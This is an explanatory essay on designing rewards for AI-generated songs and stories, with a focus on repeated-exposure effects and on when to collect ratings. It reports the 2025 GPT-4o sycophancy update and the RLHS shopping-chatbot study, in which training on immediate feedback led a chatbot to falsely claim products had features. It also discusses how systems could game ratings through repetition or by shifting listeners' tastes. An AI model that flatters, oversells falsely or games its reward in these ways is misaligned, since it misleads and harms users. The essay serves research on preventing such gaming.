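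Professionals also labeled WritingPreferenceBench, a set of comparisons used in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). Eleven evaluators trained for eight hours, then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair counted only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) instead judges stories with a language model that predicts which of two would get more upvotes on Reddit.

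Xia's team and Li's team both describe how they made their labels, but neither reports asking anyone to judge a story again at a later date. If a paid judge reads each story once, the label is close to a rating on first reading. Repeated exposure to that story can't have inflated the label, though a judge who reads hundreds of stories by one system may come to like the system's style.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a rare study that repeated its judgements, ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. Strong preferences were more consistent than slight ones (74 percent against 59), so the researchers used only strong preferences, 291 pairs in all, to develop and test their reward model. They treated the reversals mainly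 as a sign of unreliable labels. Some may have been real changes of mind, but to find out, the researchers would also have needed a second judgement on the first day.

Readers also disagree with one another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.07 among people comparing stories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a single reader's judgement has a reliability of about 0.07, a developer needs about 53 readers per pair of stories for their combined judgement to reach 0.8. Three readers would reach only 0.18. Those stories came from closely matched models, so readers should agree more when one story is plainly better.

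Audiences provide far more judgements than paid readers can. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million judgements across seven fields, including 5.7 million upvotes for stories. They screened out cues that predict votes but have nothing to do with quality, such as the time of day someone posted. Another such cue is how often voters had already encountered a work, but a developer can screen it out only if someone has recorded it.

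### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably more flattering and agreeable. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in small trials had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

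OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This explanation is plausible, but neither statement gives later ratings from the users who had liked the update, so we don't know whether they would have changed their minds or gone on enjoying the flattery. In the month-long chatbot study, warm, relationship-seeking versions lost some appeal while people grew more attached to them, so satisfaction and continued use may not rise and fall together.

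Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that repeated exposure was the cause. Users can like an agreeable answer the first time they read it, so a reward based only on first-encounter ratings could still encourage flattery. OpenAI also promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when user trials look good. A developer of songs or stories could likewise let a few editors or musicians block a release.

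### Waiting for the outcome

Immediate ratings can be badly wrong when people don't yet know how things will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a chatbot that helps a simulated shopper choose among three products. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the shopper has to ask about them.

The researchers scored the true value of each decision. Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

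One chatbot was trained on feedback that a simulated shopper gave straight after the conversation, and another on feedback that the shopper gave after finding out whether the purchase was suitable. A larger language model played the shopper and simulated the outcomes.

| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true value (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
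| After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

While a chatbot was being trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose and true value fell. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Feedback given after the outcome reduced the gap between satisfaction and true value from 1.68 to 0.23.

The researchers then tested two versions of a slightly newer model with 200 people, who received a shopping requirement and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The ratings given straight after the conversation were too close to show which version was misleading people, averaging 3.74 for the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Once people learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on buyers returning the product, was 64 percent for the first version and 23 percent for the second.

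These chatbots had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were built on models from 2023 and 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the numbers may not apply to them. But training them on immediate ratings still rewards overselling if overselling raises those ratings.

The remedy works because the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. For example, claiming that a television has 8K resolution doesn't give it that resolution. Even when the small chatbot's own model, which was less accurate, simulated the outcomes, the true value was still positive, at 0.12.

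Some creative works contain facts that come out later. For example, a reader can judge the opening of a mystery better after learning whether the clues add up. Developers could collect ratings after such discoveries, much as Gebreegziabher and colleagues propose follow-up ratings tied to what people did with a chatbot's advice. For most poems, though, the only later outcome is how much the reader likes the poem by then. The system can change how much the reader likes it by showing the poem again, whereas the chatbot could not change the product the user bought.

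### Why delayed ratings are not enough

Songs A and B from the worked example had each been played eight times before people rated them. Suppose there is also a song D that nobody has heard before, and that newcomers rate it 4.6 on either date.

| Song | Earlier plays | Immediate rating | Rating after two weeks | First-encounter rating, first evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | **5.0** | 4.2 | 4.0 |
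| B | 8 | 4.3 | **5.0** | 4.0 |
| D | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | **4.6** |

Song A has the highest immediate rating and song B the highest delayed rating, so a developer who switches from immediate to delayed ratings only replaces A with B. Newcomers rate both songs 4.0 on first encounter. They rate song D highest, but neither immediate nor delayed ratings would select it.

A system that also chooses what people hear can raise delayed ratings by repeating songs. If newcomers rate a song 3.8 and eight plays add 0.9 to its rating after two weeks, as they did for B, its delayed rating is 4.7, which is higher than D's. Playing a worse song eight times is much easier than writing one better than D.

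The repetition may also give listeners a worse evening. They rated B 4.0 on first hearing and 4.3 after eight plays. If their liking stayed in that range, they would have had a better time hearing eight new songs as good as D. Yet the system would have received a delayed rating of about 4.6 for those songs instead of 5.0.

Asking people to compare two works doesn't remove the effect of repeated exposure. *UniCreative* (2026) recommends comparisons over separate scores for creative writing, with good reason, because a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference. But if a listener has heard B eight times and D never, her choice between them still reflects the difference in exposure.

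### What to record

No single measurement is enough, since a system can raise any one of them without making better work. A developer should keep five records:

| Record | What it catches | How a system could game it | Waiting time | Lost responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per person and work | Works that score well because people have met them more often | Produce near-copies that count as new | None | Plays outside the service |
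| A random group without repeats | How much repetition has added to ratings | Make new works resemble ones the group knows | As long as the longest delay | People who leave or find the work elsewhere |
| First-encounter ratings | How much newcomers like a work | Favour instant appeal or flattery | None | Most people, if rating is optional |
| Delayed ratings | Passing boosts, and liking hidden by boredom | Repeat the work | Weeks | People who don't answer the follow-up |
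| Unprompted return | Liking that people act on | Repeat the work, or end on cliffhangers | A month or more | People who have left, or who like the work but forget its name |

Exposures are harder to count when a system generates work on request, because it can retell a story in different words. Gupta (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of over 500,000 ChatGPT conversations involved generating fiction. Some heavy users asked for variations on the same or similar stories over long periods. A log that treats each text as new would miss this repetition, so the exposure count should also include earlier works with much the same plot, characters or tune.

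Before releasing a work, the developer can randomly reserve a few percent of its audience as the group without repeats. The system shows each of them the work only once, on a randomly chosen date, and asks for a rating then. Their ratings provide the first-encounter baseline for every date. The developer has to reserve these people in advance because each person can give only one first-encounter rating per work.

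The group needs to be larger when the works' ratings are closer together. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the worked example, 200 newcomers per song would almost always be enough to detect D's lead of 0.6 over A. For an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.1, the developer would need about 3,500 newcomers per song. Measuring small differences one at a time will therefore often take too many newcomers, although a reward model can pool evidence from many similar works.

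If ratings are optional, probably too few people will give both an immediate and a delayed one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a coding assistant gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 0.6 percent of turns. At that rate, a million first plays of songs would produce 6,000 ratings. If 0.6 percent of those raters answered a follow-up, there would be 36 delayed ratings. People who rate without being asked may also have unusually strong feelings. A developer would do better to pay a small random panel and ask every member to rate.

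Waiting for delayed ratings also slows down training. If the developer updates the system every week and waits eight weeks for ratings, those ratings apply to work from eight versions ago. It makes more sense to use first-encounter ratings for routine updates, then check every few months whether the works that scored well still do.

Repetition can also increase unprompted return, which looks harder to game because people choose what to play. Manolovitz and Ogihara (2020), in *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations in Personalized Music Discovery*, gave 19 Spotify users 30 unfamiliar songs each over six weeks. Ten songs appeared once, ten twice and ten three times. The researchers sorted each person's songs by initial rating and repeated alternate ones, so that repeated songs started out about as well liked as the rest. A month later, 18 people reported which songs they had chosen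 to play again. They had returned significantly more often to songs that had appeared two or three times than to those that had appeared once.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the statistical tests treated the songs as independent, although they came from so few people. It still gives a developer good reason to compare returns only between works that the system has played equally often. A return should count only if nobody sent a reminder and the song didn't start automatically. The relistening records suggest that a return after a long gap should count for more than frequent plays.

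### Trying the reward on simulated listeners

Before using a reward on real people, a developer can check whether it encourages repetition in a simulation. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, offer a simple starting point. They represent a person's taste at step *t* as a list of numbers, *π*ₜ, and the work shown at that step as another, *v*ₜ. The rating is high when the two lists match well. After each exposure, taste changes by

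*π*ₜ₊₁ − *π*ₜ = *γ*(*v*ₜ − *π*ₜ),

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. Taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system showed, even if the person disliked it.

Suppose a listener's taste is (1, 0), where the first number is for folk and the second for electronic music. The system keeps playing her an electronic song, (0, 1), and *γ* is 0.1. After seven plays, her taste is about (0.48, 0.52), so she now likes electronic music slightly more than folk. A reward based on her current ratings would favour playing her more electronic songs, although the system produced that preference.

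Curmei and colleagues show that tracking ratings and variety can miss this. They simulated a recommender that favours works with high predicted ratings but leaves some room for chance. If tastes are fixed, no other recommender can provide more variety at the same average rating. They then built a second recommender that showed only works in the direction a person's taste had just moved. It did worse than the first when tastes were fixed, but when exposure changed tastes, it achieved both higher ratings and more variety. A developer who tracked only those two measures would have chosen the second recommender, even though it improved them by moving people's tastes by design, which the researchers consider arguably undesirable.

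A developer can test a reward on simulated listeners by fixing how much each one would like each work on first encounter, adding the effects of repeated exposure, and letting the system decide what to repeat. The reward is faulty if training leads the system to repeat works more often while choosing works that listeners would like less on first encounter. A reward based only on delayed ratings should fail this test whenever the liking added by familiarity lasts longer than the boredom caused by repetition.

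The developer should try a wide range of exposure effects because real ones vary so much. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment with pictures of made-up products in which each extra exposure raised ratings by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposures drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity, each one raised ratings by only 0.03 points. If each exposure added the same amount, eight exposures would raise ratings by 1.6 points in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

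The taste equation also omits boredom, so the simulated listener never tires of repetition. Each step towards electronic music also takes her further from folk, a trade-off that psychologists don't include in the mere exposure effect. Curmei and colleagues warn that their models need testing against real data before anyone uses them in a live system. Adding the boredom term from the earlier illustrative model, with both fast and slow fading, would make the test more demanding.

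Language models can also simulate an audience. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films, then rated 500 films chosen at random. They tended to rate those two genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This resembles a mere exposure effect, but the models may be imitating descriptions of how people behave. Simulations can show that a reward encourages repetition, but only delayed ratings from real people can establish how long the resulting liking lasts.

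### Whether lasting gains deserve a reward

Suppose the measurements show that repetition has given B a durable gain of 0.9 points. One view is that the system deserves credit for this, because people like the song more than they did before and still do two weeks later. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives the example of someone who finds her new favourite album through a music recommender, and calls this influence benign. It would be odd to count her enjoyment for less because it took several plays to develop.

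A reward based only on first encounters would also discourage work that takes time to enjoy. In Manolovitz and Ogihara's study, people began with no clear opinion of 116 of the songs they later heard again, and ended up liking 43 of them and disliking 20. The study had no comparison group, so some of these changes may have been chance, but people might never have come to like those 43 songs on a service that played each song only once. The innovative car interiors that became more attractive over repeated evaluations suggest that such a reward could also discourage unusual designs.

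The opposing view is that much of the gain may depend little on the song. Eight plays of another song might have produced at least as much lasting liking. If D gained only half as much as B, its delayed rating would be 5.05, slightly higher than B's. So the system should not get credit for all 0.9 points just because it chose to repeat B. The gain also does nothing for people who have never heard B, and those who have may not have agreed to let a system shape their taste.

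Both sides can accept that lasting enjoyment matters. They disagree about whether its cause matters too, and more data won't settle that. Data can show how much more a song gains than others would have gained from the same exposure, and a reward could pay for that difference alone:

*R* = *L*(0, *t*) + *w*[*X*(*n*, *t*) − *M*(*n*, *t*)].

As before, *L*(0, *t*) is the first-encounter baseline and *X*(*n*, *t*) is the exposure effect. *M*(*n*, *t*) is the average exposure effect for comparable works that other people heard the same number of times, with that number assigned at random. The developer chooses a weight *w* between 0 and 1.

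Suppose the average effect after eight plays and two weeks is 0.55 points, and *w* is 0.5. A's reward is 4.0 + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.55), or about 3.8. B's is 4.1 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.55), or about 4.3. If D gains the average amount from repetition, its reward is 4.6, the highest of the three. D would fall behind B only if repetition made people like D less.

Repeating every song more often doesn't raise this reward on average, because the average effect of repetition rises too. A system could still make songs off-putting at first to leave more room for gains from repetition. But if a song loses a point on first encounter and gains an extra point from repetition, its reward falls by half a point when *w* is 0.5. It would lose nothing if *w* were 1, which is a reason to keep *w* below 1.

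The right weight also depends on who chose the repeats. If a listener adds a song to her own playlist, a developer can reasonably give her lasting enjoyment full weight when deciding what to play for her. Her enjoyment doesn't justify making similar songs for everyone else, for whom first-encounter ratings are a better guide. If the system chose the repeats, *w* should be low unless notes for newcomers, or a similar test, show that listeners have come to appreciate something in the song.
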